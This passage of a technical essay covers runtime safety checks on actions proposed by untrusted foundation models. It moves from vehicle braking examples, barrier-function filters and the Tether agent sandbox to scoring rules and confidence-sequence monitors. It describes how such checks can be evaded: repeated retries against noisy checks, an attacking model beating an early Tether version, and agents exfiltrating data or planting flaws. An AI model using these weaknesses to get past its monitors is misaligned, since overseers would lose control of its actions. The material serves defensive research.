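This argument holds for any $\tilde a_t$, whether a language model, a random number generator or an attacker chooses it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Updating the network's weights would invalidate a proof about the network itself, but it does not affect this proof.

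The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then took over, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The set $S$ excludes every state that satisfies the specification now but makes a later failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the danger of entering such states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

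### The vehicle's safe set

At full braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. The safe set is therefore

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{8}$$

and full braking is the fallback. (A vehicle exactly on the boundary would stop touching the obstacle, so a real check would ask for a few centimetres more.)

Let the vehicle be 10 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s. It needs 8 m to stop, so it has 2 m to spare. The model proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s², and the code computes the next state:

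$$v=8+0.2=8.2,\qquad d=10-0.8-0.01=9.19,\qquad \frac{8.2^2}{8}=8.405$$

Since 9.19 is more than 8.405, the action passes. The vehicle speeds up towards the obstacle, which looks alarming, but it can still stop in time. At the next step the model proposes +2 again:

$$v=8.2+0.2=8.4,\qquad d=9.19-0.82-0.01=8.36,\qquad \frac{8.4^2}{8}=8.82$$

Accelerating a second time would leave the vehicle 8.36 m from the obstacle when it needs 8.82 m to stop, so the code rejects the action and brakes. The speed falls to 7.8 m/s and the distance to 8.39 m. The vehicle now needs 7.605 m to stop, so if it keeps braking, it stops 0.785 m short of the obstacle. If it had accelerated again, it would have hit the obstacle at about 1.9 m/s even with full braking from then on.

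The whole test fits in one line. The spare distance is the margin $m=d-v^2/8$ from the certificate example, and substituting the equation of motion gives

$$m_{t+1}=m_t-\left(1+\frac{a}{4}\right)\left(v\Delta+\tfrac12a\Delta^2\right)$$

The first bracket is zero for full braking and positive for every weaker action. The last bracket is the distance the vehicle covers during the step. The spare distance is lowest at the end of a step, so the code does not need to test earlier moments in the step.

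### What the argument assumes

The equation of motion has to describe the real vehicle. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², stopping from 8.2 m/s takes 11.2 m, but the vehicle above had 9.19 m when it began to brake. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. One remedy is to require safety across a range of possible system dynamics. Assuming 3 m/s² changes the safe set to $d\ge v^2/6$, which excludes even the starting state of 10 m and 8 m/s.

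The state estimate also has to be accurate. If the sensor reports an obstacle at 10 m when it is really 9.2 m away, the check still allows the first acceleration, which leaves the vehicle 1.5 cm less than the distance it needs to stop.

The fallback must work from every state in the safe set, at any moment. If the fallback is a solver that computes a safe action, it must always find one.

The check must also finish on time. After its first acceleration, the vehicle has 0.785 m to spare. If the next check overruns by one step while the vehicle coasts at 8.2 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.82 m and can no longer stop in time. A sensible design therefore brakes unless an approval arrives before the deadline.

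Finally, the model must have no way to control the brakes and throttle that bypasses the check. This is easier to arrange for a car than for a software agent that can write and run its own programs.

### Switching, correcting or attaching a proof

The Simplex architecture, a 1998 design for upgrading control software while the system runs, is the most direct form of checking actions before they are carried out. It has a high-performance unverified controller and a simpler verified one. A decision module lets the unverified controller act as long as the verified one could still recover the system, and otherwise switches to the verified one.

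Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The computationally demanding step is finding the set of states from which the verified controller recovers. They do this before deployment, for several candidate fallback controllers and many conditions. They prefer this to computing reachable sets while the robot drives, which might not finish in time. The decision module only looks up and combines the stored results, which takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under a tenth of the control period. On physical hardware, the system safeguarded a controller trained by imitation.

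Simplex replaces the whole action, whereas a safety filter corrects it as little as possible. Most filters rely on a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is zero or more on safe states and negative elsewhere. For the vehicle, $h$ can be the spare distance $d-v^2/8$. From each state, some available action $a$ must satisfy

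$$\dot h(s,a)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Well inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it has to fall more slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the action closest to the proposal that meets this condition:

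$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\tilde a_t\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s_t,a)\ge-\alpha\big(h(s_t)\big)$$

Ames and colleagues also show that the method tolerates some error. If noise pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, actions that meet the condition steer it back.

For a controller that acts in steps, the condition becomes $h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that setting $\gamma=1$ gives the plain check used above, which is the most permissive choice. With $\gamma=1$, the filter changes the second proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² to about −0.17 m/s², whereas Simplex would brake at full force. That correction uses up all the spare distance, so the vehicle must brake almost fully one step later. With $\gamma=0.2$, the filter intervenes earlier and changes even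 the first +2 m/s² to roughly −2 m/s².

The optimisation problem does not always have a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study how safety conditions can conflict with actuator limits, for instance when the filter requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver. Many robot filters avoid this infeasibility by adding a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the safety condition in exchange for a penalty. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) gives this as the standard form. The slack variable keeps the robot running, but the induction argument no longer applies, because an admitted action may take the robot out of the safe set.

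George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that an operating system could run programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier provides a proof that the program obeys the safety rules, and the operating system only checks the proof. This leaves most of the work to the supplier, because finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one is quick and takes little code. A model could do the same for the vehicle by proposing +2 together with a plan to brake fully from the next step on. The trusted code adds up the distances and checks that the vehicle would stop before the obstacle. This works even when nobody has a formula for the safe set, because the plan shows that the next state is recoverable.

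### Checks on foundation models

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, apply the induction argument to language models that schedule batteries, building heating and power stations. Normally a trusted solver computes every action, which is safe but slow. In their design, called certificate-gated prefix acceptance, the model drafts several actions at once, four in the battery task. A verifier simulates the draft and stops at the first action that breaks a constraint. From the safe part, the system keeps the longest run of actions that also passes a test of cost:

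$$c+W_k\ \le\ (1+\tau)\,W_0$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the first $k$ actions, $W_0$ and $W_k$ are learned estimates of the remaining cost before and after those actions, and $\tau$ sets how much waste is acceptable. If no part of the draft passes, the solver supplies one action.

Gemma-4-12B broke the battery's constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly. When the verifier checked its actions first, it broke none, and costs were 3.2% higher than with the solver alone. An attacker with full knowledge of the system also failed to cause any violations, but the verifier rejected all of the attacker's proposals, so the solver had to compute every action and the speed gain was lost. Zero violations were expected because feasibility can be checked exactly in these simulated tasks, so the results on speed and cost are more informative. In the power-station task, Qwen3-8B made the system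 2.96 times faster per episode on average, at 2.1% extra cost.

In the battery task, dropping the cost test and checking only safety raised costs by 44.5%. This version accepted every draft from a simple forecasting program, and it violated no safety limits. Zhou and colleagues also show why the learned estimates must not be used to decide what is safe. Even a small error in an estimate can admit an unsafe action just past the limit.

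Results for robot arms are much weaker. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a barrier function to filter the actions of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in simulated tasks with obstacles on the table. A robot has to touch some objects, so the filter must identify the target and treat the other objects as obstacles. Their system identifies the target from the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its output, and tracks every object at every step. The whole process takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available, and the optimisation accounts for only 11 of those 49.

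Without the filter, the robot hit an obstacle in 48.5 to 95% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. With the filter, it did so in 6.5 to 45.5%. This is a large improvement, but far from what the word "guarantee" suggests. The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions do not hold. The filter protects only the gripper and not the rest of the arm, fixes each object's shape at the start, and depends on a vision system to locate everything.

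Collisions still happen even when the obstacles' positions are known exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* takes the positions directly from the simulator and applies the barrier condition to ten future actions while the model is still generating them. The robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and finished 81.6% of its tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for a filter that corrects one action at a time. The simplified geometry, which treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and every obstacle as a sphere, probably contributed to the remaining collisions. Looking ahead improved task success far more than safety, because the robot could begin a detour early instead of swerving at the last moment.

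For software agents, the difficulty is knowing what an action does, because a single command can start a program that reads and sends any number of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests it makes to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. The system infers simple actions such as "copy" or "upload" from these records and checks them against a policy. It applies the changes if every action passes and discards them otherwise.

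Tether takes earlier actions into account when it checks a new one. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also gave the file its confidential label. The policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean 4, a program with a small trusted core, checked them. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, but here the proof covers the policy once, so individual actions don't need their own proofs.

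Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. A language-model monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the same attacks, and 89.2% when given Tether's policy in writing. The 344 attacks exclude those that use background processes or databases, which Tether can only block outright. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks.

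The proofs apply only after Tether has translated a command into simple actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that translation but did not prove it correct, and early versions missed some ways of linking files. An attacking model succeeded in 40% of trials against the first version and in none against the third.

### When the guarantee really is independent of the model

The induction argument requires a check that is never wrong, but many real checks are statistical because they rely on a learned critic or a noisy measurement. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) shows when the safety case still holds for any "generator", the paper's term for whatever proposes the actions.

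One common pattern breaks it. Engineers calibrate a test so that it admits any given unsafe action with a probability $\alpha$ of at most 5%, and then let the generator try again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ unsafe proposals gets through is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

This probability is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Even a non-adversarial model can make this many attempts, because planners routinely retry or draw many candidates and keep the best. If the vehicle's check takes a fresh, noisy distance reading for every attempt, a model that keeps proposing +2 will eventually be checked against a reading that is too long. If all the attempts share one reading, retrying does not raise the probability.

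The code can avoid this problem by determining the whole set of admissible actions before it looks at any proposal. Suppose the sensors show that the obstacle is between 9.5 and 10.5 m away while the vehicle travels at 8 m/s. The code assumes 9.5 m and certifies every acceleration from −4 to about +3.3 m/s². Even if the model then submits a thousand proposals, the code will reject any acceleration above that range. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability of carrying out an uncertifiable action, over all possible generators, equals the probability that the certified set contains one. Controlling the second probability is therefore necessary and sufficient for controlling the first. It may not be necessary for preventing crashes, because an uncertifiable action may still be harmless.

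Over a whole run they obtain

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\ \le\ \Gamma+\sum_t\varepsilon_t+\eta$$

$\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the estimated range, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the code certifies a wrong set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the proof about the plant and the fallback fails. If ordinary deterministic code computes the set from the range, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. Simplex and barrier filters are special cases in which the state is known exactly.

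The bound also requires that nothing the generator reports can loosen the check. Waiving the check when the model reports high confidence would violate this requirement, because a bad model can also report high confidence. The robot filter of Park and colleagues is not independent of its model by this standard. It uses the model's attention to choose which object to stop treating as an obstacle, so if the model steers the robot toward the wrong object, the filter may stop treating that object as an obstacle.

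Better software cannot make up for poor observation. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and let $\delta$ measure how well the sensors can tell the two states apart, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\bar\alpha$ limits the chance of certifying an unsafe set in the dangerous state, and $\beta$ is the chance of refusing the action in the harmless one, Wan and colleagues prove that

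$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ \ge\ 1$$

In thick fog, an obstacle 8.5 m away may look the same as one at 10 m. At 8 m/s, an acceleration of +2 is safe at 10 m but not at 8.5 m. A check that wrongly approves this action at most 1% of the time at 8.5 m must then reject it at least 99% of the time at 10 m. The vehicle can still drive safely by choosing an action that is safe at both distances, such as braking.

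### Checks that rest on uncertain judgements

Some rules depend on questions that can't be answered with a formula, such as whether a file contains personal data. A classifier gives a probability instead, and turning each probability into a yes or no at some threshold discards information. For example, if two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing a secret, neither reaches a threshold of 50%, but the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

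In June 2026 Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, showed how to bound the probability of a violation over the agent's whole history. In their example, an agent removes confidential details from file A, merges the result with file B and emails the outcome. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks something if A is sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B is sensitive. Treating the events as independent gives

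$$0.9\times0.1=0.09,\qquad 0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272$$

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, every failure occurs when A is sensitive and never when B is, so the probability is $0.1+0.2=0.30$. A rule that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but it would let the email through if the risk were calculated by assuming independence.

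The exact method searches over all joint distributions that match the known probabilities, and the computation doubles with each additional fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only single facts and pairs of facts. This makes the problem manageable and can only raise the estimate, so the result is still a valid upper bound. On recorded command-line tasks with a risk limit of 0.2, their method flagged every case whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while random sampling under the independence assumption flagged 60% of them. They generated the classifier's probabilities at random for these tests, so the results show that the approximation is close to the exact bound but don't show whether it stops real leaks. The method took 221 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for an email but too slow for the vehicle.

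The method works only if attackers cannot make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often, but many attackers would try to do so. The bound also tends to rise towards 1 over a long history, even when each individual probability is tiny.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a check fails with probability 0.0001 at each step, which sounds reliable. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

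$$1-(1-0.0001)^{36{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-3.6}\approx 0.97$$

To bring the chance of a failure within an hour down to 1%, the check could fail only about once in 3.6 million steps. Hobbs and colleagues cite a much stricter limit for commercial aviation of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. At the same number of steps per hour, that allows about three failures in $10^{14}$ steps. Road testing could not directly establish a failure rate this low.

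Whether the failures are independent also makes a big difference here. If one hidden cause made the check fail either at every step of the hour or at none, the chance of a failure during the hour would still be 0.0001. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can only add up the probabilities for each step, and the sum of 3.6 is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

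A failed check causes an accident only if the model also proposes a dangerous action at that moment. But an engineer who uses this to lower the estimated accident probability has to know how often the model proposes such actions, so the safety case depends on the model again. Wan and colleagues suggest the better approach of making the check deterministic and estimating the state with a confidence sequence, a running interval that contains the true value at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. The designer then counts a single $\Gamma$ for the whole run instead of adding a small failure probability at every step.

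### Goals, perception and progress

A check can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about meaning. An agent can plant a flaw in code it has permission to edit without breaking any rule about files or networks. *Human-AI Safety* gives an everyday example, in which an assistant should tell the user to choose a microwave-safe bowl. A filter for such advice would need a model of what the user will do next, and an error in that model would undermine the guarantee, just as a wrong braking distance would.

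The check also depends on perception. If the vision system misses the obstacle, the code has no $d$ to compare with $v^2/8$, so it approves every action, including those that lead to a collision.

A safe system may also fail to get anything done. A parked vehicle, for example, always satisfies $d\ge v^2/8$. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a filter that always picks the safe action closest to the proposal can leave a robot stuck at the edge of an obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can make a well-behaved controller come to rest in the wrong place or circle endlessly. Adding a preference for actions that lead round the obstacle, while keeping the safety condition strict, can help the robot get past it, but the induction argument still proves only that the robot will not hit anything.

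## Scoring a model's predictions against a deterministic reference

An action check relies on an equation of motion, so its guarantee fails if the vehicle does not move as the equation predicts. Engineers can test the equation while the vehicle drives, because every step produces a prediction and, a tenth of a second later, an outcome. The foundation model in the example also predicts the next position, so an aggregate monitor can record how well the equation and the model each predict. What that record means depends on how the monitor uses the reference.

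### Ways to use the reference

In the earlier example, a vehicle 30 m from an obstacle brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s. The model predicts a remaining distance of 29.10 m, and the equation of motion gives 29.01 m. If the speedometer reads too high and the true speed is 9.3 m/s, the vehicle ends the step 29.08 m from the obstacle.

A monitor can treat the reference as the truth and record a 9 cm error for the model. It needs only the two predictions, so it can compute the error before the vehicle moves. In this example, however, the model was nearly right, and most of the 9 cm came from the reference equation. A low average error means that the model reproduces the equation, including the equation's mistakes.

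The reference can also be a target. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares three temperature controllers, one of them a language model, by their mean absolute error from a fixed temperature profile. The profile is correct by definition because it describes what the operator wants, so the error measures how closely each controller follows instructions.

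A monitor can instead score both predictions against the actual outcome. The model missed by 2 cm and the reference by 7 cm, so the model did better on this step. This method requires measuring every outcome. It also only compares the two predictors, so the better one may still be inaccurate.

Finally, the monitor can ignore the foundation model's predictions and test whether the measurements are consistent with the reference itself. A deterministic reference allows only one outcome per step, so the 7 cm miss refutes it immediately, but so would any sensor noise. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models that allow a range of probabilities. In its example, an agent on a line of cells should move in the intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind changes this probability to 0.95 in one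 direction and 0.55 in the other, both outside the model's range. An alarm means that proofs based on the model may no longer apply.

| Use of the reference | What the monitor needs | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| As the truth | The outputs of the model and the reference | They disagree, and either may be wrong |
| As a competitor | Both predictions and the measured outcome | The model has predicted worse than the reference so far |
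| As the hypothesis under test | The measured outcomes | The plant does not behave as the reference describes |

The rest of this section mainly covers using the reference as a competitor, which allows a fair comparison between a stochastic model and a deterministic one.

### Scoring rules

A distance in metres has an obvious error, but a stochastic model gives a probability for each possible outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed this problem for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. If a forecast gives probability $p(x')$ to each outcome $x'$, and outcome $x$ then occurs, the Brier score is

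$$\ell(p,x)=\sum_{x'}\big(p(x')-\mathbb{1}\{x'=x\}\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{x'=x\}$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecast of 90% for one outcome and 10% for the other scores $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ if the likelier one occurs and $0.9^2+0.9^2=1.62$ if it does not. Some papers use half this value, and some reverse the sign so that higher is better.

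A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest. The Brier score is strictly proper.

An improper scoring rule can rank a deterministic reference above a model with perfect probabilities. One such rule is absolute error, the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If an event occurs 90% of the time, a model that correctly forecasts 0.9 has an expected error of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, while a deterministic reference that always forecasts 1 has an expected error of only 0.10.

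When there are two outcomes, and the one with forecast probability $p$ really occurs with probability $r$, the expected Brier score is

$$2(p-r)^2+2r(1-r)$$

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second measures the event's randomness, which no forecast can remove. If $r$ is 0.9, even a perfect model scores 0.18 on average, so an average score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

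The monitor also has to score predictions of what an action will cause, rather than the probability that a vision-language-action model may compute for each action. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves without holding anything. If the human demonstrators opened and closed the gripper at random, the model's action probabilities will show high uncertainty about the gripper, but the task will succeed either way. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore trained a separate predictor to convert the action probabilities into a probability of success, and graded it at each point in the task with a Brier score against the final result. Its scores matched or beat those of an earlier method that needs the model's internal activations.

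Other work on agents also applies scores to whole tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a well-calibrated robot as one that succeeds in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. *CUAAudit* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task. Computing these scores takes only one outcome per task, but monitoring the vehicle requires a prediction and an outcome at every step.

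### Scoring a reference that is always certain

A deterministic reference gives probability 1 to a single outcome. Its Brier score is 0 when it is right and $1^2+1^2=2$ when it is wrong, so its average score is twice its error rate. If it is right with probability $r$, its expected score is $2(1-r)$. Comparing this with the formula above shows that a model has a better expected score whenever

$$|p-r|<1-r$$

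If the reference is right 90% of the time, the model scores better with any probability between 0.8 and 1, but if the reference is right 99% of the time, the model's probability has to lie between 0.98 and 1. A stochastic model can therefore score worse than a good equation of motion just because its probability is slightly too low.

The logarithmic score, another popular proper rule, does not work for this comparison. It scores a forecast as $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome $x$, so the score is infinite if that probability was zero. A single mistake therefore makes a deterministic reference's average score infinite from then on, however good its other predictions are.

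One remedy is to replace every probability below some small limit, say 0.01, with the limit itself. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that the score is then no longer proper. Suppose a fault occurs on 0.5% of steps. A model that assigns it the correct probability has an expected score of 0.028, while a model that assigns it zero probability gets a better score of 0.023. This is a bad property for a safety monitor, and the Brier score does not have it.

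The Brier score has a different weakness when the outcome is a number, such as a distance, because the monitor first has to divide the range into cells, and the score depends on their width. If the cells are 10 cm wide, the reference's 29.01 m and the measured 29.08 m fall in the same cell, and the reference scores 0. With 5 cm cells they fall in different ones, and it scores 2. A miss of 7 m would also score 2. The continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, avoids the cells by comparing cumulative probabilities. For a single predicted distance, it equals the size of the error in metres.

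### Estimating the average score

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, designed monitors for the probabilistic models that formal verification relies on. By "alignment" they mean how closely a model's predictions match the behaviour of the real system. Their basic monitor repeats the same procedure at every step $t$:

1. Before the system moves, the model gives a probability $p_t(x)$ to each possible next state $x$.
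2. The system moves, and the monitor observes the actual next state $x_t$.
3. The monitor computes the score $s_t=\ell(p_t,x_t)$.
4. It updates the running mean, $\hat E_t=\hat E_{t-1}+(s_t-\hat E_{t-1})/t$.
5. It reports the interval from $\hat E_t-\varepsilon_t$ to $\hat E_t+\varepsilon_t$.

The interval is necessary because the running mean depends partly on luck. A good model can have a bad run if several unlikely outcomes occur in a row. The monitor is really trying to estimate the average expected score

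$$E_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{X\sim y_i}\big[\ell(p_i,X)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the system's true, unknown distribution over next states at step $i$. The theorem states that for a chosen error probability $\delta$,

$$\Pr\big(E_t\in[\hat E_t-\varepsilon_t,\ \hat E_t+\varepsilon_t]\ \text{for every } t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

These intervals form a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. If an engineer computes a new one ten times a second, the chance that at least one misses the true value keeps growing. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct wider intervals that limit this chance to 5% over an unlimited time in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. The engineer can therefore check the interval at every step and stop whenever the answer is clear.

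The theorem requires a scoring rule with fixed upper and lower limits, and a monitor that can observe each state. It does not require the steps to be independent or the system's behaviour to stay the same. If the vehicle drives from dry road onto ice, the interval remains valid for the average up to that point.

Henzinger and colleagues also write that the true distribution must be settled before the model makes its prediction. Taken literally, this would exclude controllers, because the model also chooses the action, which changes what happens next. But the underlying result of Choe and Ramdas allows the true distribution to depend on the forecast, even adversarially, provided that the forecast is fixed before the outcome occurs.

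### The differential monitor

To compare two models, Henzinger and colleagues replace the score with a score difference. If the reference gives the probabilities $q_t$, the monitor computes

$$s_t=\ell(p_t,x_t)-\ell(q_t,x_t)$$

and then updates the mean and the interval as before. If the whole interval lies below zero, the model has predicted better than the reference on average. If it lies above zero, the reference has predicted better. While the interval contains zero, the monitor gives no verdict.

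The half-width of the interval is

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,N_t\,g_t+1.76\,\sigma^2 g_t^2}+1.33\,\sigma g_t}{t},\qquad g_t=2\log\frac{\pi\log N_t}{\sqrt6}+\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $N_t$ measures how much the score differences have varied:

$$N_t=\max\Big(1,\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}(s_i-\hat E_{i-1})^2\Big)$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the width of the range of $s_t$. A difference of two Brier scores lies between −2 and 2, so $\sigma=4$. The basic monitor uses one Brier score, so $\sigma=2$.

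The formula for $g_t$, given here as Henzinger and colleagues print it, contains an error. $N_t$ starts at 1, where $\log N_t$ is zero and $g_t$ is undefined. The formula comes from a bound by Howard and colleagues, which has $1+\log N_t$ in place of $\log N_t$. The correction makes the intervals slightly wider, and the 95% guarantee holds only with it.

Choe and Ramdas used a closely related method to compare baseball forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the interval indicated that the betting odds were better on average, though FiveThirtyEight may still have been better for some kinds of game.

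### How long a verdict takes

Suppose the vehicle drives on a road with wet patches. On 90% of steps it slows as commanded, and on the other 10% it slows less. The equation of motion describes a vehicle with good brakes, so it gives slowing as commanded a probability of 1. The foundation model gives it the correct probability, 0.9.

| | Slows as commanded | Slows less | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
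| Model | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Reference | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Difference | +0.02 | −0.38 | −0.02 |

The model scores slightly worse than the reference on nine steps out of ten and is ahead overall because of the tenth. The monitor can give a verdict once the half-width falls below 0.02. The differences have a variance of $0.4^2\times0.9\times0.1=0.0144$ per step, so $N_t$ is about 14.4 after 1,000 steps and 144 after 10,000. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives:

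| | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width after 1,000 steps | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Half-width after 10,000 steps | 0.0101 | 0.0105 |
| Steps until the half-width falls below 0.02 | about 4,270 | about 4,550 |

At ten decisions a second, reaching a verdict takes seven to eight minutes of driving, though individual runs vary somewhat. A conventional test, carried out once at a step count fixed in advance, could detect the same difference in about 140 steps if the steps were independent.

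Most of the delay comes from the large value of $\sigma$. The monitor has to allow for differences of up to 2 in either direction, but here they never exceed 0.38. If engineers knew this limit in advance, they could set $\sigma=0.76$, and the corrected formula would give a verdict after about 1,230 steps. They could also get faster verdicts by using a tighter interval. Howard and colleagues recommend the "stitched" bound used here only when a simple closed formula is vital, and they describe tighter bounds that a computer can evaluate numerically. Choe and Ramdas use one of these by default.

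The monitor must score the model's probabilities, not a prediction sampled from them. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, but the monitor treats one outcome drawn from them as a definite prediction. The draw differs from the actual outcome with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, and each mismatch scores 2. The expected score is therefore 0.36, much worse than the reference's 0.20. If a model can only produce samples, engineers can draw many of them at each step and score the observed frequencies.

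### Giving dangerous states more weight

An error about the brakes matters more 10 m from an obstacle than on an empty road, but the average treats both alike. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a weighted monitor with two kinds of weight. One depends on the history so far, usually just the current state, and sets how much each prediction counts. The other depends on the outcome. The monitor reports

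$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\ell_{\omega}(p_i,x_i)}{\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the prediction at step $i$. The score $\ell_\omega$ includes the outcome weights $\omega$. To compute it, the monitor multiplies each forecast probability by the weight of that outcome, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, applies the Brier score, and multiplies the score by the weight of the outcome that occurred. The rescaling keeps the rule proper.

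For the wet road, let "slows as commanded" have a weight of 0.05 and "slows less" a weight of 1. The model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.045 and 0.1, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69. Its expected score is 0.062, while the reference still scores 0.20 because it gave the dangerous outcome zero probability. A differential monitor using these weights would reach a verdict after about 890 steps instead of 4,550.

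The weight for ordinary outcomes must not be zero. If it were, the rescaling would raise the probability of "slows less" to 1 for any model that assigns it a nonzero probability. A model that assigned it a probability of one in a million would then get the same perfect score as one that assigned it 10%.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrated the purpose of the weights with a small system that has a group of safe states. In the model, the system can never leave this group once it enters, and the probability of staying safe from the start is 0.9. The real system can leave, so it eventually reaches an unsafe state and the true probability is 0. A wrong prediction about movement within the group does not affect safety, but a single exit invalidates the proof. The researchers therefore gave full weight to predictions made inside the group and to transitions out of it, and weights of 0.1 and 0.05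 to the others. In a simulated test, the weighted monitor detected the difference between model and system earlier than the unweighted one.

Weights can also make a monitor ignore harmless errors. In a second test, a model of bank lending was wrong about how often each group applied for loans but right about how often each group received them. The weighted monitor checked only the lending decisions and correctly found no difference between model and reality, while the unweighted monitor reported one. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge having no systematic method for deriving weights from a specification. Someone must therefore decide in advance which states are dangerous, and an unexpected danger will carry a low weight.

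### Tests on Markov chains

Henzinger and colleagues tested the differential monitor on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program that computes probabilities for such models. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. They gave every state a 1% chance of returning to the start so the chain could not get stuck. They then made two faulty models of each chain, one by adding random noise to the probabilities and the other by inverting them so that unlikely transitions became likely.

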